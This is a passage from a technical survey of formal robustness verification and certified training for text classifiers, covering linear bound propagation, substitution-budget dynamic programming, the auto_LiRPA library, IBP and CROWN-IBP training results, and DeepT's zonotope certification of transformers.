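The last step is a residual connection because it combines $h$ with the output of a small block that also takes $h$ as input. Here $h$ ranges from 0 to 1, and $u$ ranges from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The backward pass computes a lower bound on $y$ as follows.

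| Node processed | Lower bound on $y$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| $y$ | $h-p$ |
| $p$ | $h-0.5u-0.25$ |
| $u$ | $0.5h$ |
| $h$ | $0$ |

The coefficient of $p$ is $-1$, so the rule for $p$ uses the upper line, $0.5u+0.25$. The residual connection already gives $h$ a coefficient of 1, and substituting $h-0.5$ for $u$ adds $-0.5$ to it. The total, 0.5, is positive, so the rule for $h$ uses the lower line. CROWN gives this line slope 0 because the range of $x$ extends further below zero than above it. The resulting lower bound on $y$ is 0, which is its true minimum.

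Processing $h$ separately for each path would give a worse bound. The residual connection has coefficient 1 and contributes at least 0. The path through the block has coefficient $-0.5$, so its lower bound uses the upper line, $(x+2)/3$, which rises to 1 at $x=1$. The lower bound on $y$ would then be $-0.5$, no better than the bound from interval bound propagation (IBP).

Xu and colleagues give a slightly larger example, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. IBP bounds the output between $-56$ and $32$, forward mode between $-56$ and $24.3$, and backward mode between $-42$ and $24.3$. The exact range is $-33$ to $18.9$.

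The rules for nonlinear operations require the range of their inputs. CROWN computes each range with a separate backward pass, which becomes too slow on large graphs. It is faster to get the ranges from IBP or forward mode and run the backward pass only for the final output. With IBP ranges, bounding each output takes time of the same order as an ordinary run of the network, and a two-class classifier has only one margin to bound. Forward mode takes longer here because each of its linear functions has 2,048 coefficients when all 64 coordinates of every word in a 32-word text can vary.

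### Minimising over sentences

The backward pass ends with a bound on the margin in terms of the word vectors. Write $\hat w_t$ for the word that actually stands at position $t$ and $e(\hat w_t)$ for its vector. The bound is then

$$m\;\ge\; b+\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t^\top e(\hat w_t).$$

For an embedding ball, the dual-norm formula gives the minimum of the right-hand side. For a synonym substitution set, Xu and colleagues minimise the same expression over the vectors of the permitted words. Each position contributes to the expression independently, so if the number of replacements is unlimited, the minimum is found by picking the permitted word with the smallest $a_t^\top e(\hat w_t)$ at each position.

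This can be much tighter than minimising over a region that encloses the words. Suppose a word has the vector $(0,0)$, its two synonyms have the vectors $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the coefficients are $a_t=(1,1)$. All three words contribute 0, so replacing the word does not change the bound. The smallest box around the three vectors also contains $(-1,-1)$, so minimising over the box would lower the bound by 2.

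Xu and colleagues also allow a *budget* $\delta$, a limit on how many words can change at once. They handle it with a dynamic programme, a method that builds the answer from the answers to shorter versions of the problem. Let $g_{i,j}$ be the smallest value of $b+\sum_{t\le i}a_t^\top e(\hat w_t)$ when exactly $j$ of the first $i$ words are substitutes. Word $i$ either stays or gives way to its most harmful substitute, so

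$$g_{i,j}=\min\Bigl(g_{i-1,j}+a_i^\top e(w_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1}+\min_{w'\in S(w_i)}a_i^\top e(w')\Bigr).$$

With no replacements, $g_{i,0}=b+\sum_{t\le i}a_t^\top e(w_t)$. For impossible cases, such as two replacements among one word, $g$ is set to infinity. The lower bound on the margin is the smallest of $g_{n,0},\dots,g_{n,\delta}$.

For example, a text might have three replaceable words and a linear bound of 1.5 before any are replaced. The most harmful substitutes at the three positions lower the bound by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. The table below shows the lowest value that substitutions up to each position can produce, with all later words unchanged.

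| Positions considered | 0 replacements | 1 replacement | 2 replacements | 3 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| first | 1.5 | 1.1 | – | – |
| first two | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | – |
| all three | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The entry is 0.4 because replacing the third word lowers the 1.1 by 0.7, while keeping it leaves the larger 1.0 from the row above. The minimum is 0.4 with a budget of two and 0.3 with a budget of three. Both are positive, so both are certificates, provided the linear bound holds for all the sentences in question.

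Sorting the positions by their drops and subtracting the largest ones gives the same answer, $1.5-0.7-0.4=0.4$. This works because the bound is linear, so a substitute at one position lowers it by the same amount whatever words are at the other positions, and because every replacement uses one unit of the budget. In the network itself, the effect of one substitute can depend on the others, and the linear bound's coefficients and constant have to allow for every such interaction.

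A 32-word text with eight substitutes per word has about 244 billion versions with at most six replacements. Minimising the linear bound over all of them requires only 288 products $a_t^\top e(w)$, one for each original word and each substitute, and a small table like the one above.

### What the intermediate ranges must cover

The linear bound holds only for inputs that keep every neuron inside the range used for its relaxation, so these ranges must cover every sentence in the perturbation set, including sentences with several replacements. In the example, 0.4 and 0.3 come from the same linear function. Both are certificates if the ranges used to compute that function cover up to three replacements. If the ranges cover only two, only 0.4 is a certificate, because a third replacement could push a neuron outside its range and make the linear bound false.

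Ranges that are wider than necessary are always safe, but they loosen the relaxations. IBP produces such ranges because its boxes let all words vary at once, whatever the budget. When IBP computes the ranges and a backward pass computes the final bound, the budget affects only the final minimisation. Forward mode can also apply the dynamic programme to intermediate neurons, because it has a linear function of the word vectors for each one.

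Huang and colleagues had earlier used the budget within IBP for convolutional networks. They enclosed the perturbation set in a region whose corners each change a single word, but by $\delta$ times the difference between the original word's vector and its replacement's. Any combination of $\delta$ replacements is the average of $\delta$ such corners, so the region contains it. This can give tighter ranges when the first layer adds up many neighbouring words, as a convolution does. A transformer first computes queries, keys and values separately at each position, so the method only multiplies each word's possible change by $\delta$. With a budget of six, ignoring the budget and letting every word vary gives tighter ranges.

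### A test on an ordinary transformer

Xu and colleagues tested these methods on sentiment classifiers for SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The transformer had one layer, four attention heads and a hidden size of 64, and its layer normalisation had no scaling step. They truncated texts to 32 tokens. They generated substitutes with Jia and colleagues' procedure, with a language-model filter that rejected any word that made the sentence more than about 150 times less probable.

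With ordinary training, the transformer classified 82.0% of the unaltered test examples correctly. The three methods gave the following verified accuracies, in per cent.

| Ranges + final bound | $\delta=1$ | $\delta=2$ | $\delta=3$ | $\delta=4$ | $\delta=5$ | $\delta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP + IBP | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| forward + forward | 60.6 | 47.1 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 35.0 |
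| forward + backward | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 38.7 |

IBP's figure is the same for every budget because its calculation doesn't use the budget. The 0.6% and 38.7% figures for six replacements are for the same network, so the whole difference comes from the verification method. The backward pass adds about four percentage points to forward mode, although both use the same ranges. The remaining gap up to 82.0% could come from loose bounds or from rewordings that fool the classifier.

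The same methods failed on an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words one after another. The LSTM classified 84.9% of the unaltered examples correctly, but no method certified more than 0.6% of them. This is probably because an LSTM applies its nonlinear operations again at every word, so the bounds loosen with each word, whereas the transformer has only one layer. Since auto_LiRPA's bounds are differentiable, Xu and colleagues could train both kinds of network to have better bounds, which raised verified accuracy above 70%.

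### The library today

Using auto_LiRPA takes only a few lines of code. The user writes a model in PyTorch, wraps it in `BoundedModule`, attaches a perturbation set to the input and calls `compute_bounds`. The manual, *API Usage*, lists IBP, forward mode, CROWN, α-CROWN and several combinations as methods for computing the bounds. The library keeps the perturbation set separate from the propagation of bounds. Each type of set, including norm balls and synonym substitutions, has its own `concretize` function, which turns the final coefficients into a number. A researcher can therefore define a new kind of text change without deriving new bounds for attention.

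auto_LiRPA's *Examples* still provides the 2020 text-classification experiment, with training code and a pretrained transformer and LSTM. Its verification commands compute IBP ranges and then run a backward pass. Attention multiplies two perturbed matrices, which can take a lot of memory. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* describes a setting that computes IBP ranges for such products without expanding every elementary multiplication. If the library doesn't support an operation in a model, users can write a bounding rule for it by following auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*.

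Much of the library's later development has supported α,β-CROWN, a verifier that repeatedly splits a problem into smaller ranges and uses auto_LiRPA to bound each one. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*, α,β-CROWN won the international competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025 and ranked first on every scored benchmark in 2025. The newest entry in that description, from December 2025, is about the stability of control systems.

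These victories are little evidence of how well the verifier works on text classifiers. The verifier's β-CROWN method is complete for networks whose only nonlinear operations are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs, according to MathWorks, whose MATLAB software has an interface to the verifier. Attention uses exponentials and products, which are not piecewise linear. A 2025 extension, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, handles products, but its transformer experiments use Vision Transformers, which classify images.

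A certificate can also be false because the program that computes it has an error in one bounding rule, even if the underlying theorem is correct. LeanDojo's *TransformerEncoderVerify* addresses this risk with a separate checker, written in the proof assistant Lean, for the kind of certificates auto_LiRPA produces. Its example is a small fixed graph with a softmax, residual connections, layer normalisation and a feed-forward network.

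## Certified training on worst-case bounds

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the unperturbed training texts. That loss does not depend on how tightly a verifier can bound the network's outputs, so two networks can classify every text identically and still differ greatly in what a verifier can prove about them.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give different bounds for two linear networks that compute the same function. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let a network compute $h_1=x_1+x_2$, $h_2=x_1-x_2$ and $y=h_1+h_2$. The $x_2$ terms cancel, so $y=2x_1$ lies between $-2$ and $2$. IBP gives both hidden neurons the range $-2$ to $2$ and therefore puts $y$ between $-4$ and $4$. A second network with $h_1=2x_1$ and $h_2=0$ computes the same $y$, and IBP gives its exact range.

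For two linear layers with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and input half-widths $r$, the exact output half-widths are $|W_2W_1|\,r$, while IBP gives $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$. The two are equal for every $r$ if, for each input and output, the nonzero products of weights along the connecting paths all have the same sign. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) derives conditions of this kind and reports that training on IBP bounds brings networks close to meeting these conditions, while training without IBP barely tightens the bounds.

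### The objective and its schedule

Certified training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on the worst input in each perturbation set:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,c)}\;\max_{x'\in\mathbb{S}(x)}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x'),c\bigr).$$

The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the smallest margin, so certified training minimises a proven upper bound instead. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which falls as the margin $m$ rises. If $L$ is a lower bound on the margin, the worst loss is at most $\log(1+e^{-L})$. This upper bound is 0.47 for $L=0.5$ and 3.05 for $L=-3$. Each step in calculating $L$ is differentiable with respect to the weights except at isolated kinks or jumps, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise the bound.

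At the start of training, however, the bounds are so loose that they give little guidance. Jia and colleagues therefore trained on a weighted sum,

$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\text{original text})+\kappa\,(\text{upper bound on the worst loss}),$$

and raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.8 on film reviews. They also enlarged the perturbation set gradually. Each substitute's vector starts at the vector of the original word $w$ and moves to its proper place as a factor $\tau$ rises from 0 to 1:

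$$e(w')\;\leftarrow\;\tau\,e(w')+(1-\tau)\,e(w).$$

With this schedule, a convolutional network (CNN) reached a verified accuracy of 72.5% on 1,000 development reviews. Using the full set from the first step lowered the CNN's accuracy to 67.6% and an LSTM's from 62.5% to 43.7%. When $\kappa$ was also at its final value from the start, the LSTM recovered to 62.0%, but the CNN did not recover. The drop in accuracy therefore came partly from combining the full set with a changing $\kappa$.

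### Interval training on synonyms and typos

The box that Jia and colleagues drew around each word's options can be much larger than the set of options, as in the earlier example with vectors at $(0,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. In the coordinates $u=a+b$ and $v=a-b$, these options become $(0,0)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(0,2)$, and their box shrinks to a line segment. The classifier can learn such a change of coordinates because they put a trainable layer between the pretrained word vectors and the rest of the network, and applied it to each option before drawing the box. Without the layer, or with the box drawn before applying it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% verified accuracy on the development set.

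The training experiments used the IMDB film reviews and SNLI, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, the attacker could change only the hypothesis. A bag-of-words model combines the word vectors, ignoring their order, and the attention model for SNLI compares words in the premise with words in the hypothesis. The figures are percentages.

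| Task and model | Ordinary training: under attack | Ordinary training: verified | Certified training: under attack | Certified training: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 | 0.8 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 | 0.1 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 | 2.3 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 | 1.4 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

Jia and colleagues report 75% accuracy under the genetic attack for both tasks, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. The proven lower bounds are 74.2% and 72.7%. Because the upper and lower bounds are so close, neither a better verifier nor a stronger attack could change them much. Each epoch of this training took two to four times as long as an epoch of ordinary training.

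Although the LSTM did worst on IMDB, an LSTM can learn to carry information over several words in a way that IBP can verify. In a small artificial task, the label depended on whether the first and last words of a sequence matched, and the attacker could replace every word between them with any word in the vocabulary. After certified training, IBP certified the LSTM on all 1,000 test sequences.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, ran a similar experiment on shallow CNNs and limited the number of changes. This left few enough altered versions of each text to check them all, so they could measure exactly how often a classifier stays correct under every allowed change. With up to three changes, a film-review sentence from SST had at most 5,136 synonym versions and about 1.4 million typo versions, in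 which characters are replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard. They compared certified training with adversarial training, which uses an attack to find the most harmful examples and adds them to the training data.

| Training | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: under attack | Synonyms: exact | Typos: clean | Typos: under attack | Typos: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
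| Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certified (IBP) | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Higher verified accuracy can mean that certified training made a network more robust or only easier to verify. Exact accuracy shows that it did make these small networks more robust, though how much depended on the perturbation set. On synonyms, certified training raised exact accuracy by 1.9 points over adversarial training and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 3.3 points. On typos, it raised exact accuracy by 47.3 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 4.8 points. The adversarially trained network looked safe against typos only because the attack missed most of the harmful ones.

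Huang and colleagues also found that IBP could verify many more examples when word vectors were adjusted to put synonyms closer together, even if the network was trained normally. They did not study recurrent or attention-based networks, and they expected IBP's bounds to be looser in deeper networks.

### Training a transformer on SST-2

Xu and colleagues extended certified training to a transformer and included linear bounds in the objective. Their method generalises CROWN-IBP, which earlier work had used on image classifiers. CROWN-IBP takes the neurons' ranges from IBP and, during training, mixes the margin bound from a single backward pass with the one from IBP alone,

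$$L=\beta\,L_{\text{backward}}+(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

and lowers $\beta$ from 1 to 0. The mixture is a valid lower bound because both of its parts are. The linear bounds thus guide the early phase, when IBP is very loose and training on it can be unstable, and the last phase uses IBP alone.

For SST-2, Xu and colleagues trained the same one-layer transformer that they had verified after ordinary training, and a bidirectional one-layer LSTM of the same hidden size. Training lasted 25 epochs. During the first 10, the substitutes moved to their full distance and $\beta$ fell to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with verified accuracy for budgets of one and six replacements. The certified rows are averages over five training runs with a training budget of six.

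| Network | Training | Clean | Verified, 1 replacement | Verified, 6 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | ordinary | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |
| Transformer | IBP | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer | linear bounds, then IBP | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| LSTM | ordinary | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM | IBP | 79.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| LSTM | linear bounds, then IBP | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

(For ordinary training, the table shows the best result from any of the methods tested.)

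Certified training doubled the transformer's verified accuracy at six replacements. It also narrowed the range containing the true robust accuracy, from 38.7–82.0% for the ordinary network to 77.4–78.5% for the best certified one. The LSTM went from almost no certificates to about as many as the transformer, so its earlier failure was due to its weights rather than its architecture.

The advantage of linear bounds over IBP nearly disappears after this training. At six replacements, it is 38 points on the ordinary transformer and 0.8 points on the certified transformers. The 0.8-point difference exceeds the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points), but its cause is unclear. The IBP figures do not change with the budget, which suggests that Xu and colleagues verified each network with the same kind of bound they had used to train it. Part of the difference could therefore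 come from the verifier. For the LSTM, the difference of 0.4 points is well within the variation between runs.

Accuracy is nearly constant across budgets because IBP does not take the budget into account. A network whose training ends on IBP therefore learns to withstand replacements at every position, whatever budget the earlier phase used. Xu and colleagues also tried keeping linear bounds to the end, with a training budget of one. That transformer had slightly higher clean accuracy, 79.2%, but its verified accuracy fell from 77.0% at one replacement to 73.9% at six.

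### Bounding the loss directly

Xu and colleagues introduced another technique, *loss fusion*, to make training on linear bounds affordable when there are many classes. With $K$ classes there are $K-1$ margins $m_i=y_c-y_i$, one for each rival class $i$, and the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell=\log S,\qquad S=1+\sum_{i\ne c}e^{-m_i}.$$

The standard approach computes a lower bound for each margin and inserts them into this formula, which takes time proportional to the number of classes, $K$. Loss fusion instead treats $S$ as the network's output and finds an upper bound on it with one backward pass, so the time no longer grows in proportion to $K$.

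The result can also be tighter. Suppose three classes give the margins $m_1=1+t$ and $m_2=1-t$, with $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. Each margin can fall to 0, so bounding them separately gives $S\le 3$ and a loss of at most 1.10. But the margins always sum to 2, so they cannot both be 0. For $z$ between $-2$ and $0$, the exponential lies on or below its chord, so $e^{z}\le 1+0.432z$. Adding the chords for $z=-m_1$ and $z=-m_2$ cancels $t$ and gives $S\le 2.135$, or a loss of at most 0.76, which is the exact maximum.

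On Tiny ImageNet, an image dataset with 200 classes, an epoch for one large network took about 5,600 seconds without loss fusion and 119 seconds with it, in both cases with the largest batch that fitted into memory. A classifier that sorts texts into hundreds of topics would also benefit. A two-class task such as SST-2 gains essentially nothing, because it has only one margin to bound and no second rival whose margin could vary in the opposite direction. The fused bound can even be slightly looser in this case, because the chord needs a range for the margin before the backward pass has improved it.

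### The price in clean accuracy

Every certified network in these experiments was less accurate on unaltered text than its ordinary counterpart.

| Task and network | Ordinary | Certified | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, synonyms, CNN | 89 | 81 | 8 |
| SNLI, synonyms, bag of words | 83 | 79 | 4 |
| SST, synonyms, CNN | 84.8 | 81.7 | 3.1 |
| SST, typos, CNN | 79.8 | 74.2 | 5.6 |
| AG News, typos, CNN | 89.5 | 87.6 | 1.9 |
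| SST-2, synonyms, transformer | 82.0 | 78.5 | 3.5 |
| SST-2, synonyms, LSTM | 84.9 | 79.4 | 5.5 |

The drops are not strictly comparable because the tasks, substitute lists and limits on replacements differ. For instance, the networks for AG News, a collection of news articles, had to handle at most two typos.

The loss of accuracy already appears on the training data. The certified IMDB network of Jia and colleagues classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network achieved on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Lowering the weight $\kappa$ on the bound recovers some clean accuracy but loses some robustness.

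Certified training also rewards a network for relying on words that the attacker can't change. Jia and colleagues noticed this and deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary that supplied the substitutes, so that a network couldn't rely on them. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary also had no substitutes. Verified accuracy doesn't measure how much a network relies on these words, and a network that relied on them would have no protection against an attacker with a longer list of synonyms.

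### Whether tighter bounds train better networks

Jia and colleagues suggested that tighter bounds might reduce the underfitting. A looser bound overstates the worst loss, so training on it constrains the weights more than necessary. CROWN certifies far more than IBP on an ordinary network, so one might expect it to be better for training too.

Experiments on image classifiers have often shown the opposite. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of bound using the same small convolutional network on handwritten digits. They measured each bound's tightness on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified examples against perturbation radius. They then trained a network with each bound and certified it with the same bound, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

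| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| IBP ranges with a final CROWN pass | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

IBP was best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested. The result for hBox is the most informative because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. It uses intervals only at ReLUs whose input can change sign and treats everything else exactly. hBox can certify any weights that IBP can, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox. Its worse results must therefore come from the search for good weights.

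Jovanović and colleagues trace it to two properties of the training loss. One is discontinuity, as in the example $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, where $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and $w$ is a trainable weight. For $w$ just below 0, the ReLU's input range extends further below zero than above, so CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0, which gives the bound $y\ge 1$. For $w$ just above 0, it switches to slope 1, which gives only $y\ge w$. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ crosses 0, although neither the network nor the IBP bound changes abruptly there, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the drop.

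The other property is *sensitivity*, a measure of how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. As the first layer's weights move in a straight line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear, while CROWN's are ratios of polynomials, because each chord has the slope $u/(u-l)$ and both limits depend on the weights. With three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the degree can reach 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. DeepZ, which uses parallel lines for each ReLU, is continuous but just as sensitive, and trained no better than CROWN on the digits. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix these defects by changing the relaxations, but improving one property usually worsened another, and no variant beat IBP.

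CROWN-IBP training is compatible with this account. It can often outperform pure IBP, but it ends on the IBP loss, which is continuous and simple. Xu and colleagues also ended on the IBP loss when they trained a transformer with linear bounds followed by IBP.

A later method keeps the tight bounds and smooths the loss instead. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens shallow local optima. On digit images with pixel changes of up to 0.1, ordinary gradient descent gave a certified accuracy of 91.2% with IBP and 90.0% with CROWN's bounds. Smoothing raised the CROWN result to 91.5–91.9%, depending on how they approximated the average. With changes of up to 0.3, plain IBP training still reached a higher certified accuracy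 on the same network (77.2%) than smoothed training with CROWN's bounds (74.3%).

IBP's advantage also depends on the network. Training on CROWN's bounds beat IBP by 53.2% to 45.4% on a larger CNN for colour photographs, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, even without smoothing. Smoothing added another 1.7 points. Balauca and colleagues certified all these networks with the same complete verifier, whereas Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the same bound used to train it. Computing CROWN's bounds took too much computation for the largest network in the comparison, which had 17 million parameters. A method that combines IBP with adversarial training reached 63.2% on that network.

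Small differences between training methods should be interpreted with caution. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024) tested all methods with the same certification method and carefully tuned settings, and found that much of the claimed advantage of recent methods over older ones disappeared.

All of this evidence comes from images. The closest comparison on text is the SST-2 transformer that Xu and colleagues trained on linear bounds throughout. With a budget of one replacement, the same as in training, its verified accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 77.3% for the schedule that finished with IBP. The tighter bounds brought no visible gain, but a 0.3-point difference on a one-layer network is too little evidence to settle whether they help on text. It is also unknown whether synonym sets behave more like small pixel changes, where tight bounds can give better results, or like large ones.

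Little work from 2025 and 2026 appears to use linear bounds for certified training of text transformers, and even less appears to apply such training to pretrained encoders such as BERT. Recent papers on word substitution use other methods. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* trains networks to be less sensitive to input changes, using matrices that bound how much the output can change in response. *S-GBT* adds a bound on how quickly the gradient can vary, so that a linear and a quadratic term together limit the effect of a substitution. Training penalises both terms, and the reported gain in certified accuracy over earlier methods is up to 23.4%.

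## DeepT: certifying transformers with zonotopes

CROWN-BaF encloses each quantity between two linear functions but does not record which operation caused the gap between them. When the bounds on two quantities are loose for the same reason, the slack therefore cannot cancel. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, which Gregory Bonaert, Dimitar Dimitrov, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev presented at the programming languages conference PLDI in 2021, introduced DeepT, a verifier that keeps this record by enclosing the network's values in *zonotopes*.

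### Shared noise symbols

A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of directions $g_1,\dots,g_k$, called generators:

$$\Bigl\{\,c+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\,g_j \;:\; -1\le\eta_j\le 1\Bigr\}.$$

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes reaching any point of the set by starting at the centre and moving along each generator by some amount $\eta_j$ between $-1$ and $1$. These amounts are the *noise symbols*. The neurons share these symbols, but each has its own coefficients.

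Take two neurons with

$$h_1=3+2\eta_1+\eta_2,\qquad h_2=2+2\eta_1-\eta_2.$$

Since $h_1$ ranges from 0 to 6 and $h_2$ from $-1$ to 5, interval arithmetic bounds $h_1-h_2$ between $-5$ and 7. Subtracting the two expressions instead cancels $\eta_1$ and leaves $1+2\eta_2$, which lies between $-1$ and 3. The possible pairs $(h_1,h_2)$ fill a parallelogram of area 16, while the interval box has area 36.

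*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the use of zonotopes in verification to Girard's 2005 work on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and credits Gehr and colleagues with bringing them to neural networks in 2018. Du, Ji and colleagues used zonotopes in Cert-RNN, a verifier for recurrent networks, because intervals lose the correlations between variables.

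Sums, subtractions and scalings are exact on zonotopes, as *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* notes, so a linear layer adds no slack. A nonlinear operation adds a new symbol. For a ReLU whose input $y$ lies in $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, a standard rule is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y)=\lambda y+\mu+\mu\,\eta_{\text{new}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l},\quad \mu=\frac{-lu}{2(u-l)}.$$

For every $y$ in the range, some value of $\eta_{\text{new}}$ between $-1$ and 1 makes this equation true. The rule encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines.

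A zonotope can always be turned into a pair of linear bounds. If the first $k$ symbols describe the input and the rest come from relaxations, a neuron with centre $c$ and coefficients $\beta_j$ satisfies

$$c+\sum_{j\le k}\beta_j\eta_j-\sum_{j>k}|\beta_j|\;\le\; z\;\le\; c+\sum_{j\le k}\beta_j\eta_j+\sum_{j>k}|\beta_j|.$$

This conversion discards information that later layers could have used. Forward mode gave an upper bound of 1 for the earlier example network, which subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ from itself for $y$ in $[-1,1]$. The zonotope expression for the ReLU is $0.5y+0.25+0.25\,\eta_{\text{new}}$, and subtracting it from itself gives exactly 0. Zonotope propagation therefore runs from input to output, like forward mode, but keeps some of the cancellation that otherwise requires a backward pass.

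The drawback is that the two lines must be parallel. At $y=-1$, the expression above allows values down to $-0.5$, although a ReLU is never negative. CROWN can avoid this by choosing a lower line with slope 0, but neither representation is tighter in every case.

### Balls in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms

Noise symbols that vary independently between $-1$ and 1 describe an $\ell_\infty$ ball exactly, but not an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ ball. Enclosing an $\ell_2$ ball in a box would be sound but very loose, as with IBP.

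DeepT therefore uses a *multi-norm zonotope*, which has a second group of symbols $\phi$ that obey a joint limit:

$$z=c+\alpha^\top\phi+\beta^\top\eta,\qquad \|\phi\|_p\le 1,\quad -1\le\eta_j\le1.$$

The symbols $\phi$ describe the movement of the word vectors, and every relaxation adds ordinary symbols to $\eta$. The dual-norm formula gives the range of $z$ as

$$c\pm\bigl(\|\alpha\|_q+\|\beta\|_1\bigr),\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

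For $z=2+0.3\phi_1-0.4\phi_2+0.1\eta_1$, the half-width is $0.5+0.1=0.6$ with an $\ell_2$ ball and $0.4+0.1=0.5$ with an $\ell_1$ ball. A classical zonotope gives $0.7+0.1=0.8$ in both cases.

### Multiplying queries and keys

Write two factors as $x=c_x+\delta_x$ and $y=c_y+\delta_y$, where $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$ contain all the noise symbols. Then

$$xy=c_xc_y+c_x\delta_y+c_y\delta_x+\delta_x\delta_y.$$

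Everything except the last term is linear in the symbols, so the zonotope represents it exactly. The last term is quadratic, so the verifier bounds it by an interval and represents that interval with a constant and one new symbol. DeepT has two methods for finding the interval, one fast and one precise.

The fast variant bounds each factor's deviation separately and multiplies the limits. The precise variant expands the product into terms $\eta_i\eta_j$ and uses the fact that a square $\eta_i^2$ lies between 0 and 1, whereas a mixed term can lie between $-1$ and 1. In the earlier example, $x=2+t$ and $y=3-t$ for $t$ between $-1$ and 1, so the product is $6+t-t^2$. The fast variant bounds $-t^2$ between $-1$ and 1, while the precise variant bounds it between $-1$ and 0.

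| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range of $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 12 | 2 to 12 |
| CROWN-BaF's planes | $5+t$ | $7+3t$ | 4 to 10 |
| Zonotope, fast | $5+t$ | $7+t$ | 4 to 8 |
| Zonotope, precise | $5+t$ | $6+t$ | 4 to 7 |
| Exact | | | 4 to 6.25 |

For a single product, the fast bounds are the average of CROWN-BaF's planes and the mirror-image planes that touch the other two edges of the rectangle, so their average gap over the rectangle is the same as CROWN-BaF's. Any systematic advantage of the fast variant must come from elsewhere, mainly from the symbols that products share with the rest of the network.

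The precise variant can also bound an attention score more tightly, because the score is a sum of products and this variant adds the coefficients of each pair of symbols over all coordinates before bounding anything. Suppose the query deviates by $(\eta_1,\eta_1)$ and the key by $(\eta_2,-\eta_2)$. The quadratic part of the score is $\eta_1\eta_2-\eta_1\eta_2=0$, and the precise variant gets exactly 0. The fast variant bounds each coordinate's product between $-1$ and $1$, so it gets an interval from $-2$ to $2$. However, the precise variant's computation grows with the square of the number of symbols, while the fast variant's grows linearly.

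### Rewriting the softmax

CROWN-BaF bounds the exponentials, their sum, the reciprocal of the sum and then a product. Dividing the numerator and denominator of a softmax weight by $e^{s_i}$ removes the product:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{s_j-s_i}}.$$

DeepT relaxes this second form, which suits zonotopes because it depends only on differences between scores, and subtraction cancels shared symbols. For example, let $s_1=1+2\eta_1$ and $s_2=2\eta_1$. The perturbation moves both scores by the same amount, so $s_2-s_1$ is always $-1$ and the first weight is always $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. With separate intervals for the two scores, the same weight could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

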